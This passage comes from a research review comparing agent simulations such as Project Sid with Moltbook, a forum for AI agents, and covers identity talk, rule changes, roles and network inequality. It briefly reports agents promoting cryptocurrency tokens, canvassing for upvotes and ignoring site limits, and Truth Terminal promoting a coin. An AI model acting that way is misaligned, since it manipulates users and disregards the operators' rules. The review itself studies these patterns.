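The phases may also reflect a change in who was posting. Jiang and colleagues counted only 429 posts on the site by the end of 29 January, and 217 agents that had created a post or a submolt. Two days later there were 44,411 posts and 12,684 such agents. The "tribal bonding" phase is therefore based on a few hundred posts, many of them probably introductions, since new members of a forum tend to introduce themselves. The "stable society" consists mostly of agents that were not there in the first phase, some of them promoting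 tokens. Showing that a society had matured would require following the same agents from the first day to the ninth to see whether their posts changed.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents shared any beliefs or only reproduced patterns from their training data. If they only reproduced patterns, the comparison with millennia is no longer persuasive, because the training data already included descriptions of the institutions that developed over those millennia.

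### Memory, consciousness and "my human"

Agents in Smallville and *Project Sid* played humans, so they had no reason to discuss what it is like to be an agent. Moltbook's agents discussed it from the start. "Every morning I wake up with no memories and check my own diary", one wrote. Another wanted to be the first agent to pay its own server bills. Agents usually call their owner "my human", and one asked for upvotes so it could use a cryptocurrency's fees to find its human a girlfriend.

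These examples come from *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 106,136 English-language posts by their titles. Software grouped similar titles into 150 clusters, and two of the researchers named the clusters and combined them into six themes. Consciousness and identity was the largest theme, with 30.9 per cent of posts, followed by code and infrastructure (22.0 per cent), markets and tokens (18.0 per cent), community rituals (15.7 per cent) and security (8.0 per cent). Help for humans came last with 5.4 per cent, although most owners had presumably installed the software for that purpose.

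Other methods give very different figures for talk about being an AI.

| Study | Posts up to | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 31 January | Posts whose main content was the agent's identity, memory, consciousness or existence | 11.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 4 February | Posts whose titles fell into the consciousness and identity clusters | 30.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | Posts in a keyword category for consciousness and agency | 12.9% |
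| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | Posts using terms such as "consciousness" or "autonomy" | 29.2% |

Jiang and colleagues had a language model assign each post to one of nine categories. The model agreed with human labels on 91.9 per cent of the 381 posts that people had also labelled, so theirs is the best-checked figure in the table. They put another 20.3 per cent of posts in a separate category for abstract views on subjects such as philosophy and power. Li and colleagues had no such category, so they may have counted some of those posts under consciousness. Together, the figures suggest that in the first days about one post in nine was mainly about being an AI, and up to three in ten touched on the subject.

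Zhang and colleagues sorted agents' writing by keyword and found that consciousness and agency accounted for 12.9 per cent of posts but only 5.8 per cent of comments. They also divided the agents into four equal groups by how much identity language each agent used. The group that used the most interacted with 38 per cent fewer partners than the next-highest group.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, asked who writes the posts that speak for AI agents as a group. They counted a post as a strong identity claim if it referred to agents collectively, as in "we agents", and did at least two of three other things: described a situation that agents share, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or stated what agents are owed, obliged to do or threatened by. A language model applied these criteria to posts from 19 April to 3 May 2026. The main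 analysis covered 1,362 posts, of which 1,062 concerned outside events such as court rulings, security breaches and new models, and 300 were ordinary posts for comparison.

A few busy accounts wrote most of the posts that made the agents look like a population growing conscious of its rights. Only 78 posts made a strong claim, and they came from 26 of the 227 authors. Two authors wrote 44 per cent of them and five wrote 62 per cent. Strong claims appeared in 11.9 per cent of posts about law and regulation and 3.0 per cent of ordinary posts, but one author wrote almost half of the claims in the law and regulation posts. Once Cha and Kim allowed for differences between authors, the gap was no longer statistically reliable.

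A few accounts would probably dominate any subject on Moltbook, since a tenth of the authors wrote 78 per cent of all posts in those two weeks. The labels are also uncertain, because a second model gave the same label to only 19 of 50 posts that the first had marked as strong claims. The definition covers only collective claims, so it leaves out the agent with the diary, which wrote about itself and made no demands on behalf of others. Private musing of that kind may be spread across more accounts. Cha and Kim add that an owner's prompt could produce the same pattern as an agent committed to a cause.

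### When models speak as themselves

Closer precedents come from conversations in which models had no human character to play. In 2024, Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist, set two instances of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other and published the results as the Infinite Backrooms. One conversation produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme. Ayrey then trained another model, Truth Terminal, on material of this kind and gave it an account on X, where it preached the religion. That October, someone launched a cryptocurrency on the same theme, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Moltbook went through much the same sequence in its first week, with a lobster-themed religion.

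Anthropic described a similar drift under more controlled conditions in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. Its researchers let two instances of the model talk freely, with hardly any instructions. Nearly every conversation turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. Many then moved to gratitude and spiritual language, and ended in emoji or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points, and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

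People had also seen such talk in their own chatbot conversations. Astral Codex Ten describes Spiralism, a family of faiths in which the AI announces in flowery language that the light of consciousness has awakened it, and calls its human partner a Flamebearer. Emergence is a simple version of Spiralism. On Moltbook, agents began talking this way without a human partner.

### Training data, character and setting

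A common explanation for all this is that agents replay their training data. Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit and of science fiction about machines that wake up, and Moltbook puts them on a site that looks like Reddit. Some posts are hard to explain in any other way, because the agents describe a past that would fit a human poster. One agent described rereading *Accelerando*, a science fiction novel, "as an AI", which implies that it had first read the book as something else. Another thanked a fellow agent for a better way of working and said that it used to spend weeks debating software architecture, although its kind of software had existed for only a few weeks.

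*Mind Viruses* offers more systematic evidence that these themes come from the models themselves. When Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved prompts to spread various causes, the same style kept appearing whatever the cause, with talk of consciousness, persistence and "resonance", and science fiction role play. An agent campaigning for whales asked its colleagues about insights "still trembling from the deep". The researchers suggest that models may associate such language with the spread of ideas. A single model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the prompts in each generation, so the results may partly reflect that model's own style, although prompts also had to work on other models to be kept.

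But training data alone cannot explain why *Project Sid*'s villagers discussed dance parties, since their model, GPT-4o, had also been trained on science fiction. Its training supplied many possible roles, and the researchers assigned one with a village, neighbours and an inventory. On Moltbook, agents read in the default persona file that they are becoming someone, and on the site that they are among other agents. Imitations of other websites appeared within days, and they suggest that a setting changes the form of agents' posts more than the character that companies trained into the models. On AgentChan, a copy of the notoriously abusive forum 4chan, agents used the forum's formatting correctly but were not especially offensive.

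Claude's conversations with itself also turned to consciousness, although they involved no forum, no persona file and no owner with a token to sell. So the setting on Moltbook cannot be the whole cause, at least for agents that run on Claude. The remaining explanation is the model's training, which includes both the text it read and the character that Anthropic gave it afterwards. The conversations cannot separate the effects of these two. Comparing the same model before and after its character training would help identify the causes, as would an experiment on Moltbook in which some agents ran without the default persona file.

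Posts can be "replay" and still describe something real. Many of Moltbook's agents did lose their memory between sessions and relied on their files to carry on. Some posts described a system for surviving a full context, or the seven scheduled jobs an agent had found when it checked its own timers. A model may have learned from fiction to call the memory loss a "void between sessions", but the loss is a real fault in the scaffold.

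Smallville and *Project Sid* did not model talk about being an AI, because their designers cast every agent as a human. The Infinite Backrooms anticipated such talk, including the step from a joke religion to a token. This match is stronger than most, since human forums give no reason to expect it. But two copies of one model were enough to produce the pattern, so the Backrooms anticipated a tendency of the models that thousands of owners later brought to Moltbook.

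## Written rules and division of labour

*Project Sid* gave some of its Minecraft villagers a tax law as well as a religion. Altera's researchers wrote the law and the procedure for changing it, then measured what the agents paid before and after a vote. Moltbook's operators write the site's rules, and they changed its instruction files six times in its first five weeks. Those changes are roughly comparable to the *Project Sid* experiment, except that the agents didn't vote on them.

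### A tax in Minecraft

The taxed society had 29 agents. Twenty-five were ordinary taxpayers with occupations assigned by the researchers. Three influencers campaigned either for or against the tax, and an election manager in a remote spot ran the voting. The constitution set the tax at 20 per cent of an agent's inventory, to be deposited in a community chest. A tax season began every two minutes and lasted 20 seconds, during which the software signalled the agents to deposit their tax.

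Each run took 20 minutes. The agents gave their opinions of the constitution at five minutes, the election manager turned these into amendments at six, and the taxpayers voted at seven. Everyone received the new constitution at ten minutes, after five tax seasons, and five more followed.

Before the vote, taxpayers deposited about 20 per cent on average, whichever side was campaigning. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and payments fell to 9 per cent. The researchers ran each version four times, and payments fell when the influencers opposed the tax and rose when they favoured it.

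They also ran the simulation with a constitution that could not be changed. The influencers still campaigned and the taxpayers still gave their opinions, but payments did not change. This control is the best part of the experiment because it separates the effect of the campaign from the effect of the law. Campaigning changed what agents said they wanted, but they paid a different amount only after the written rate changed. In a third version, the researchers removed the agents' social, goal and grounding modules, and payments rose after the vote even when the influencers opposed the tax. Because the researchers removed these modules together, the result does not show which of them mattered.

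The researchers supplied the tax, the chest, the timetable, the ballot and the official who counted the votes. They nearly supplied the new rate too, because they wrote in the description of one anti-tax influencer, a warrior called Thorin, that the tax should be around 5 to 10 per cent, the range the amended constitution adopted. The agents contributed opinions, votes and deposits. *Project Sid* acknowledges that, because its models learned from human writing, the simulation cannot show an institution such as democracy arising for the first time.

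The agents could nevertheless choose not to pay. The researchers had left out police as too complicated to build, so a taxpayer that paid nothing would have faced no penalty. But every taxpayer received a signal when it was time to pay, so the experiment did not measure whether agents keep a rule that they have to remember by themselves.

### Six changes to Moltbook's files

Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They found 41 snapshots from 30 January to 5 March 2026: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md. They compared each version with the one before and identified six changes. They measured activity for a week before and a week after each change, except the last, for which the period after was four days.

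This is a natural experiment. Every agent that fetched the file received a new version at about the same time, so the researchers could compare behaviour before and after each change as though they had made it themselves.

| Date (2026) | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Median wait for a first comment: 36 to 51 seconds |
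| 8 February | In its first 24 hours, an agent may write 3 posts and 20 comments and join 1 new community | First-day posts and comments per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| 25 February | Agents must solve a maths puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser advice on following others | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629; posts and comments flagged as spam: 8.3% to 15.6% |
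| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616; comments with an upvote: 4.4% to 4.8% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints changed behaviour immediately, while agents ignored soft guidance until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Their main example is upvoting, which the files had long recommended but which was not added to the checklist until March.

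These six changes provide little evidence that an instruction in the checklist carries more weight than one elsewhere, though it may well do so. After upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose by only 0.4 percentage points, and the share of posts with one fell slightly, from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. Agents had therefore already been upvoting posts when it was only recommended. Authors also returned to their threads no more often after answering replies became a step.

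### Other causes of the shifts

In Minecraft, the researchers could compare a society whose law changed with one whose law did not. Moltbook had no group of agents that kept the old files, so something else that happened in the same week could have caused the shift, and a lot was happening in February.

The new-agent limits look like the clearest success, with first-day activity down by 88 per cent. Almost all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from an average of about 29 per new agent to 0.4, while posts dropped only from 3.8 to 3.6. The limit on comments was 20, far above the new average, and the limit on posts was three, which the average still exceeded.

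A change in who was joining would explain both oddities. The number of new agents nearly tripled, from 24,478 in the week before the limits to 68,629 in the week after. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which follows 148,000 agents through the site's first month, reports that 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February, the day after the limits appeared, were commands for creating units of a token called mbc-20. An account set up to create tokens has no reason to comment. Comments also fell across the whole site, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day to under 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, although the new limits did not apply to older agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues could have separated the effect of the limits from that of the surge in token commands by comparing new agents with older ones over the same days.

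The flood also makes the ban on cryptocurrency promotion look more effective than it probably was. The flood peaked in the week before the ban, so the number of token posts would have fallen on 14 February even without the ban. It fell by 83 per cent, but other posts fell too, so the share of token posts only went from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. In the week from 25 February, their share was 53.1 per cent, higher than before the ban.

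The number of posts halved in March after the checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed. No server can enforce a rule about motives, so this may be the best evidence from the site that agents followed a written instruction. But the drop is measured from a surge in late February, and agents still posted more afterwards than in the week before the surge.

Even where a limit did cause the drop, agents may not have chosen to obey it. A taxpayer in Minecraft could refuse to pay, but a web server can reject an agent's fourth post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening to 13 OpenClaw agents run on Moltbook for a week. When an agent reached one of the site's limits, its sessions kept running but nothing appeared on the site. Similarly, a post stays invisible until the agent solves the maths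 puzzle. After 25 February two thirds of posts were stuck waiting for a solution, yet the agents wrote more than twice as many posts a day as before.

The first limit, of 31 January, had no visible effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the crowd of new arrivals that followed, but their own data on the busiest accounts suggest a simpler explanation, that these accounts ignored the limit and the server didn't enforce it. Among the 100 most active agents that were still posting in March, a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second, although comments were supposed to be 20 seconds apart. The busiest agent produced 58,995 posts and comments at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. No language model can read a checklist and write a comment that fast, so these accounts were probably scripts that sent text straight to Moltbook's server and never opened the instruction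 files. *Project Sid* had no such members, since every taxpayer ran on the researchers' own software.

### Do agents follow their own files?

Wilson and colleagues come closer to a controlled test because they wrote their agents' files. One agent had OpenClaw's default settings. Four had different persona files, four ran on different models, and four had different versions of AGENTS.md, the file for operating rules. All 13 used the same seven-step checklist, and a timer activated each one about every 20 minutes, some 400 times in the week.

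The persona files had the largest effect. The Oracle, told to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged nine words per post or comment, compared with 92 for the default agent and 261 for the Explainer. Agents on the site seldom disagree, but the Contrarian used phrases of disagreement such as "I'd push back" about three times as often as the default agent. The operating rules had less effect. Of the four agents compared on these rules, two had to check every action for accuracy and safety beforehand and two could act freely, but all four averaged between 66 and 93 words.

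Each version had only one agent, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The timer's prompt also included an instruction for the persona agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which is similar to the signal at tax time. Counting words cannot show whether an agent checked its facts before posting. The experiment does show that an agent on the live site can follow a written description closely for a week while surrounded by thousands of others that do not share it.

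Agents also complained when others broke a community's customs. Feng and colleagues found mbc-20 commands in 47 of 160 submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency. They collected 886 posts in which agents discussed the commands, and a language model classified 305 as complaints. In one, an agent called its feed "90% JSON blobs", after the format of the commands. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforced community norms, which is too strong if complaining counts as enforcement. The complaints may have had no effect, though, because agents had no means of stopping the flood of commands and almost nobody used the downvote.

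The simulations did, then, anticipate obedience to written rules, but only in a narrow sense. In Minecraft and on Moltbook, agents tended to act on text that reached them together with an occasion to act. Moltbook offers another sign of this that doesn't depend on dates. Every posting example in the 41 snapshots uses "general" as the destination, and 63.4 per cent of all posts went there. Token commands account for much of that share, but if those posted in general are excluded, the submolt still held about 38 per cent of the remaining posts, even though agents could choose from 5,400 communities.

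This match is weak evidence that *Project Sid* works as a model of agent societies, since instruction tuning alone could lead agents to follow a checklist. The simulation's more distinctive result was that agents can vote to change a law and then obey the new one. Moltbook offers no comparable case because its agents can't vote on its rules. The broader idea of a law-abiding population of agents held up poorly on Moltbook, where some accounts never read the rules.

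### Thirty villagers and their trades

*Project Sid*'s experiment on roles used 30 agents in one village for 20 minutes. They all had the same personality and started with nothing. Their memories contained the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave with ore and the village square. They shared the goal of surviving and building an efficient community, and the software prompted each agent for a subgoal every five to ten seconds. After the run, GPT-4o inferred roles from each agent's subgoals, five at a time.

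The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept the same role throughout. The roles depended on the shared goal the researchers gave them. A military society had scouts and strategists, and an artistic village had curators and collectors. Agents without the social awareness module did not settle into lasting roles.

To measure how varied the roles were, the researchers used entropy. If pᵢ is the share of agents in role i, then

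H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of the agents' roles is zero if every agent is a farmer and highest when all roles are equally common. High entropy alone does not show specialization, because 30 agents that changed jobs at random every minute would also have high entropy, so the researchers also tracked each agent over time.

The prompt had a large effect on how long the roles lasted. It includes the agent's current subgoal and offers the choice of a new one, but with an instruction to keep the current one unless the agent has none or has already accomplished it. A subgoal such as ensuring a stable food supply is never finished, so an agent that had chosen farming was instructed to keep farming. In the report's example of a persistent farmer, the five subgoals are nearly identical and cover less than a minute of the run.

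The researchers did less to produce the variety of roles. The prompt listed what the other agents were doing but didn't tell the agent to pick something different, and identical agents could all have gone to the farm. The agents still got some hints. They remembered farmland and a cave full of ore, which made farmers and miners likely, and the prompt forbade them to become builders.

Agents' actions also matched their roles. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared the land, guards crafted fences, and artists picked flowers. This shows that agents carried out their plans, which is an achievement in Minecraft, where an agent may promise a pickaxe and then do something else. It is not independent evidence of a division of labour, because GPT-4o had inferred the roles from the agents' subgoals, and the software showed agents those same subgoals when they decided what to do.

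### Profiles and topics on Moltbook

Moltbook's agents show little sign of specializing by subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared each agent's public profile with the communities where it posted, and found that 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Most communities did not specialize either, and the travel community contained nothing about travel. The researchers sorted posts into 13 topics and calculated the entropy of the topic mix in each of the 863 communities with at least ten posts. It was 2.0 or higher, which they regard as a melting pot, in 798 communities (92.5 per cent), and only 12 had a clear focus.

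High entropy was a sign of success in the Minecraft village, where it was measured across the whole village and meant that different agents had taken on many different roles. Here it is a sign of failure, because it is measured within each community, and a forum that divides up its subjects has many communities that each cover few topics.

Both of Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures give an exaggerated impression. A community with between four and about seven equally common topics would score 2.0, depending on the base of the logarithm, so a melting pot need not contain all 13 topics equally. In the typical community the leading topic had 23 per cent of posts, three times an equal share. The mismatch between profiles and communities arises partly from where agents post. Most agents with a linked owner used only one community, and for many of them it must have been the general community, which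 matches no particular interest. An agent that describes itself as an AI assistant and posts about AI in the general community counts as a mismatch, even though its posts fit its profile. Such agents are common, as 62 per cent of profiles mention AI or technology.

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing profiles with the posts and comments themselves. They turned both into numerical representations of their meaning and scored how similar they were. As a baseline, they paired each text with a random agent's profile and set the threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded. When texts were paired with their own author's profile, 5.8 per cent of posts and 11.0 per cent of comments exceeded it. Posts therefore fitted their author's profile hardly better than a random agent's, and comments did somewhat better. In a community where everyone claims to be a helpful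 AI assistant, another agent's profile fits nearly as well as the author's own, but such uniform profiles also show a lack of specialization.

The fit also loosened over time. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, whereas the villagers in Minecraft stuck to their trades. The drop is small, and may have occurred because profiles written at registration went out of date.

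An agent's profile is also a poor guide to its assigned persona. Wilson and colleagues' agents followed their persona files closely, but those files are private, and the public profile may be a line that the agent or its owner wrote once to sign up. A strong persona did not confine an agent to one subject either. The Contrarian favoured philosophy and AI but posted in seven communities, and the Explainer posted in nine. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had the default persona, posted only in the general community.

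### A job in a village and a topic on a forum

In the Minecraft village, food and tools took work to obtain, and an agent could see that someone else was already farming. On Moltbook, an agent that writes about philosophy leaves no necessary work for another agent to do, and it gains nothing by keeping to one subject. Many of the agents also have jobs elsewhere. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes them as personal assistants and coding agents that use the site on the side, like programmers who visit a question-and-answer forum. A coding agent that posts about consciousness has therefore not given up coding.

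Roles on the forum are a fairer equivalent, since a discussion needs some members to start threads, some to answer and some to pick out what is worth reading. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for such roles among 90,704 agents active up to 20 February, classifying them by their activity on the site rather than their profiles. By their thresholds, 91.0 per cent were generalists, 8.4 per cent mainly started discussions and 0.5 per cent mainly commented. Only 20 agents specialized in upvoting others' work.

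Many of the agents labelled "generalists" did very little. Yee and Koh also grouped agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions, and 93.5 per cent fell into a single cluster with little activity. An agent that posted twice and left had no chance to specialize, so it would be fairer to calculate the share of specialists among agents that stayed. The high score for separation between clusters, 0.91 out of a possible 1, mostly reflects the gap between the inactive majority and everyone else, as Yee and Koh point out.

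The active minority did divide into roles to some extent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the first 12 days, found strong differences in how agents commented, and a separation between accounts that commented widely and accounts whose posts attracted the comments. It is doubtful that these positions lasted, because *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tracked the network day by day and found that the most influential agents were soon replaced. Some of the division may also come from the owners, since an account that only comments may be running a script that does nothing else.

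Dividing labour should also help agents get things done together, and Yee and Koh tried to measure this. Among 60,045 technical threads, they found only 164 in which at least three agents exchanged five or more comments over at least half an hour. They scored these threads for code, tests, valid syntax and comment quality, and compared them with similar threads by a single agent. The joint threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower, and only 6.7 per cent met the threshold for success. Yee and Koh note that harder problems may draw more agents. A useful discussion that contains no code also scores badly. Still, if Moltbook's agents were dividing up technical work in public, there should have been more than 164 such threads. The agents in AI Village did divide up tasks, but they had a common goal and a handful of colleagues, conditions much closer to those in the Minecraft village.

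The stable specialization seen in *Project Sid* did not predict how agents behaved on Moltbook. Roles lasted in *Project Sid* largely because the prompt told agents to keep their subgoals. Identical agents took on different roles mostly without being told to. Moltbook contradicts that second result, but only weakly, because the site gave its agents hardly any work to divide. A better test would give agents on a live network a job too large for one of them, let them see what the others were doing, and leave out the instruction to keep their subgoals.

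## Unequal attention and the shape of the network

On Moltbook, some agents comment on hundreds of others, and a few accounts collect most of the votes. A simulation from December 2023 had suggested that language-model agents would form an unequal network if they could see who was already popular. The researchers gave the rise of sites like Chirper.ai as one reason for their study, so their simulation is closer to a forecast about agent-only networks than the Smallville or Minecraft simulations are.

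### Newcomers choosing from a list

De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, grew a network one member at a time. At each step they told GPT-3.5-turbo that it had entered a virtual social network and had to connect to a specified number of people from a list. The list showed each existing member's random three-character name and number of connections. They shuffled it every time so that no member could benefit from its position. The software then added the links the model had chosen and updated the counts before the next member joined. These agents had no personas or memories, wrote no posts and made no further choices after joining.

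The design follows the Barabási–Albert model, a standard account of how networks such as the web grow. Its central idea is preferential attachment, meaning that newcomers tend to link to members that already have many links. The probability π that a newcomer picks a member with k links is

π(k) ∝ k^μ

where the attachment exponent μ sets how strongly popularity attracts newcomers.

Suppose a network has four members and one is linked to each of the other three, so the central member has three links and the others have one each. If μ is 1, a newcomer making one link picks the central member with probability 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50 per cent, and each of the others with probability 17 per cent. If μ is 0, popularity has no effect and all four have a 25 per cent chance. If μ is 2, the central member's chance rises to 9/(9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 75 per cent. Each new link also raises the count the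 next newcomer sees, so an early lead tends to grow.

In a large network, most members have a similar number of links when μ = 0. When μ = 1, the network is scale-free, meaning that the share of members with k links follows a power law, k^−α. Most members then have few links and a small number have very many. When μ is above 1, the network is hub-and-spoke, and a handful of members have nearly all the links.

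De Marzo and colleagues ran four versions of the simulation, varying whether newcomers saw the link counts and whether members kept their names.

| Names | Link counts | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Shown | Hub-and-spoke |
| Fixed | Hidden | Unequal, but older members had no advantage |
| Reshuffled at every step | Shown | Scale-free, with older members ahead |
| Reshuffled at every step | Hidden | Random, with little inequality |

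In the second version, some members became far more popular than others, even though newcomers had only meaningless names to go on and were expected to choose more or less at random. The model chose certain strings of letters more often, perhaps because they were common in its training text, so the same members kept being picked. Reshuffling the names removed this advantage, but the preference for well-connected members remained. It produced a power law with an exponent α of 1.93, which means that members with ten times as many links are about 85 times rarer.

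De Marzo and colleagues present the scale-free network as their main result and consider the hub-and-spoke network unrealistic. But members of a real platform keep their names, and their popularity is often visible, as in the first version of the simulation. Taken literally, the simulation therefore predicted that agent-only networks would be even more unequal than human ones. Two differences should weaken the effect in a live network. Its agents run on various models, which may favor different names, and they see a feed of posts instead of a complete list of members.

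The exponent α is also lower than 3, the theoretical value for a large Barabási–Albert network with μ = 1, and a lower value means more inequality. The model may have favoured popular members more strongly than the rule requires, or the networks, with at most 2,500 members, may have been too small for a good estimate.

Newer models still follow popularity. In Music Lab, a 2006 experiment, people chose songs with or without seeing what others had chosen. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the experiment with agents running on 13 different models. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if all the choices go to one song. The average coefficient was 0.446 when agents chose independently, 0.706 with weak information about popularity and 0.794 with strong information. Even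 the agents that chose independently favoured some songs, much as GPT-3.5-turbo favoured some names.

### Comments and votes on Moltbook

De Marzo and Garcia, who had worked on the simulation, later measured Moltbook. The October 2026 revision of Garcia's study covers the site from its opening to 6 October and finds heavy tails in comments per post, posts per submolt and subscribers per submolt. Half a per cent of the posts received about 62 per cent of all comments.

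Spam accounts for part of that concentration. Automated accounts had posted some 10 million comments, about half of those collected, on 33,578 posts, which the researchers removed before fitting curves. Among the remaining posts with at least 100 comments, the power-law exponent was 2.22, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for Reddit, so the largest discussions were relatively rarer on Moltbook than on Reddit.

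A power law described the comments well only during the launch. Over the full eight months, a lognormal distribution, whose extreme values thin out faster, fits better. A power law also fits poorly to the links between agents in *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of interactions among 11,874 of the site's agents over 30 days. The fitted exponents range from 1.95 to 2.83, which puts the simulation's 1.93 just below the range, but because of the poor fit the paper advises against calling the network a pure power law. Moltbook's network is therefore very unequal but may not be "scale-free".

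Attention to a post also fades with time. Garcia calculated the relative growth in a post's comments over each half-hour, so going from 20 comments to 22 counts as 10 per cent growth. This growth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier research had found on Twitter. The fitted curve is slightly steeper, so a ten-hour-old post grows at about a seventeenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, rather than the tenth that exact inverse proportion would give. The pattern hardly changed between February and August. The 2023 simulation could not have shown this decline, because its links never expired and every newcomer saw the whole network.

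Upvotes on Moltbook grow more slowly with the size of a post's discussion than they do on Reddit, where the two are roughly proportional. On Moltbook, upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. The number of direct replies to a post grows in proportion to the size of its discussion on both sites.

Garcia tested four explanations for the upvote pattern and rejected them all:

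- Large discussions might attract more downvotes. But downvotes made up only 0.31 per cent of votes, and subtracting them changed nothing.
- Agents might vote for well-known authors and ignore the discussion. But upvotes lagged behind comments whether the authors had low, middling or high karma, the site's score for each account.
- Upvotes might stop arriving before comments do. But when the researchers compared posts of the same age, the exponent was even lower, at about 0.67.
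- Arguments might attract replies without approval. But upvotes lagged slightly more in discussions where agents mostly agreed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the gap between comments and upvotes to the agents' checklist, which left out upvoting until March. But if agents were generally less likely to upvote, upvotes would fall by the same proportion in small and large discussions, and the exponent would stay at 1.

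Repeated commenting might explain the lower exponent. An agent can comment on a post 50 times but can presumably upvote it only once, so a few talkative agents would add far more comments than votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 58,747 cases in which one agent wrote at least five comments under another agent's post and dominated the thread. Garcia's spam filter removes posts with fewer than one distinct author per five comments, so many milder cases remain in the data. A simple check would be to count the agents in each discussion instead of the comments.

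How unequal Moltbook appears depends on what is counted. For the first 12 days, *Let There Be Claws* found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts but 0.992 for upvotes, so attention was much more concentrated than writing. Over 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues report 0.779 for upvotes across posts and 0.935 for karma across agents, although their paper elsewhere gives 0.776 and 0.966. They call the upvote figure the "post Gini", but it does not measure how unevenly agents posted.

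The karma figure is weak evidence of whom agents chose to reward. The account with the most karma had 235,000 points and only four posts. No post in the dataset received more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned it about 31,000 points at most. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts were given their karma from outside. The top five averaged ten posts each and together held 551,000 points, roughly a sixth of all karma on the site.

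### Comparisons with human networks

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped the replies among 17,417 agents in a crawl of 2 February. The most popular tenth received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Hou and Ji call this extreme, but they give no equivalent share for human networks, and upvotes are much more concentrated. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) also finds strong concentration of activity and engagement on all the human platforms it covers, at levels that are generally stable over time.

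A clearer difference is that Moltbook's highly connected agents interacted mostly with poorly connected ones, whereas well-connected people in human social networks tend, if anything, to be linked to each other. The number of outgoing links also varied more between agents than the number of incoming links, with a few agents commenting on an exceptional number of others. The 2023 simulation could not produce such agents because every newcomer made the same number of links, and an agent could become a hub only if others picked it.

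*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five communities that have the same names on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, offmychest (for personal confessions), technology and trading. The posts and comments came from the same two weeks, 27 January to 9 February 2026.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Posts and comments | 73,899 | 189,838 |
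| Gini coefficient of activity per author | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Share written by the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Most posts and comments by one author | 4,219 | 216 |
| Authors who wrote only once | About 42% | About 63% |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |

About 50 accounts thus wrote nearly half of the Moltbook material, and the busiest averaged 300 posts and comments a day. Inequality ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 across the five Moltbook communities and from 0.46 to 0.70 on Reddit, where it was highest in the consciousness community. Some human forums therefore come fairly close to Moltbook's level of inequality.

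The comparison probably exaggerates some of the differences. Most Reddit users in the sample wrote only once in the two weeks studied, and a longer period might reveal more regular contributors. The five communities also made up a large part of early Moltbook but only a tiny part of Reddit, so a Reddit user active in several communities would often have been active outside these five. When Goyal and colleagues looked at the most active authors in a Reddit sample with as many authors as Moltbook, the share in more than one community rose to 2.4 per cent, still far below Moltbook's 33.8. They could not distinguish agents that decide for themselves from accounts that follow a script or an owner's orders.

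### Heavy tails from simple rules

The main objection to crediting the simulation is that many simple processes produce heavy tails. *Local network growth* (2026), which reviews models of such processes, notes that growth and preferential attachment reliably lead to a power law, but that newcomers to a real network cannot compare every member's link count. Simple local rules have the same effect without that comparison. For example, if each newcomer picks a member at random and links to one of that member's contacts, well-connected members gain more links because they are on more contact lists.

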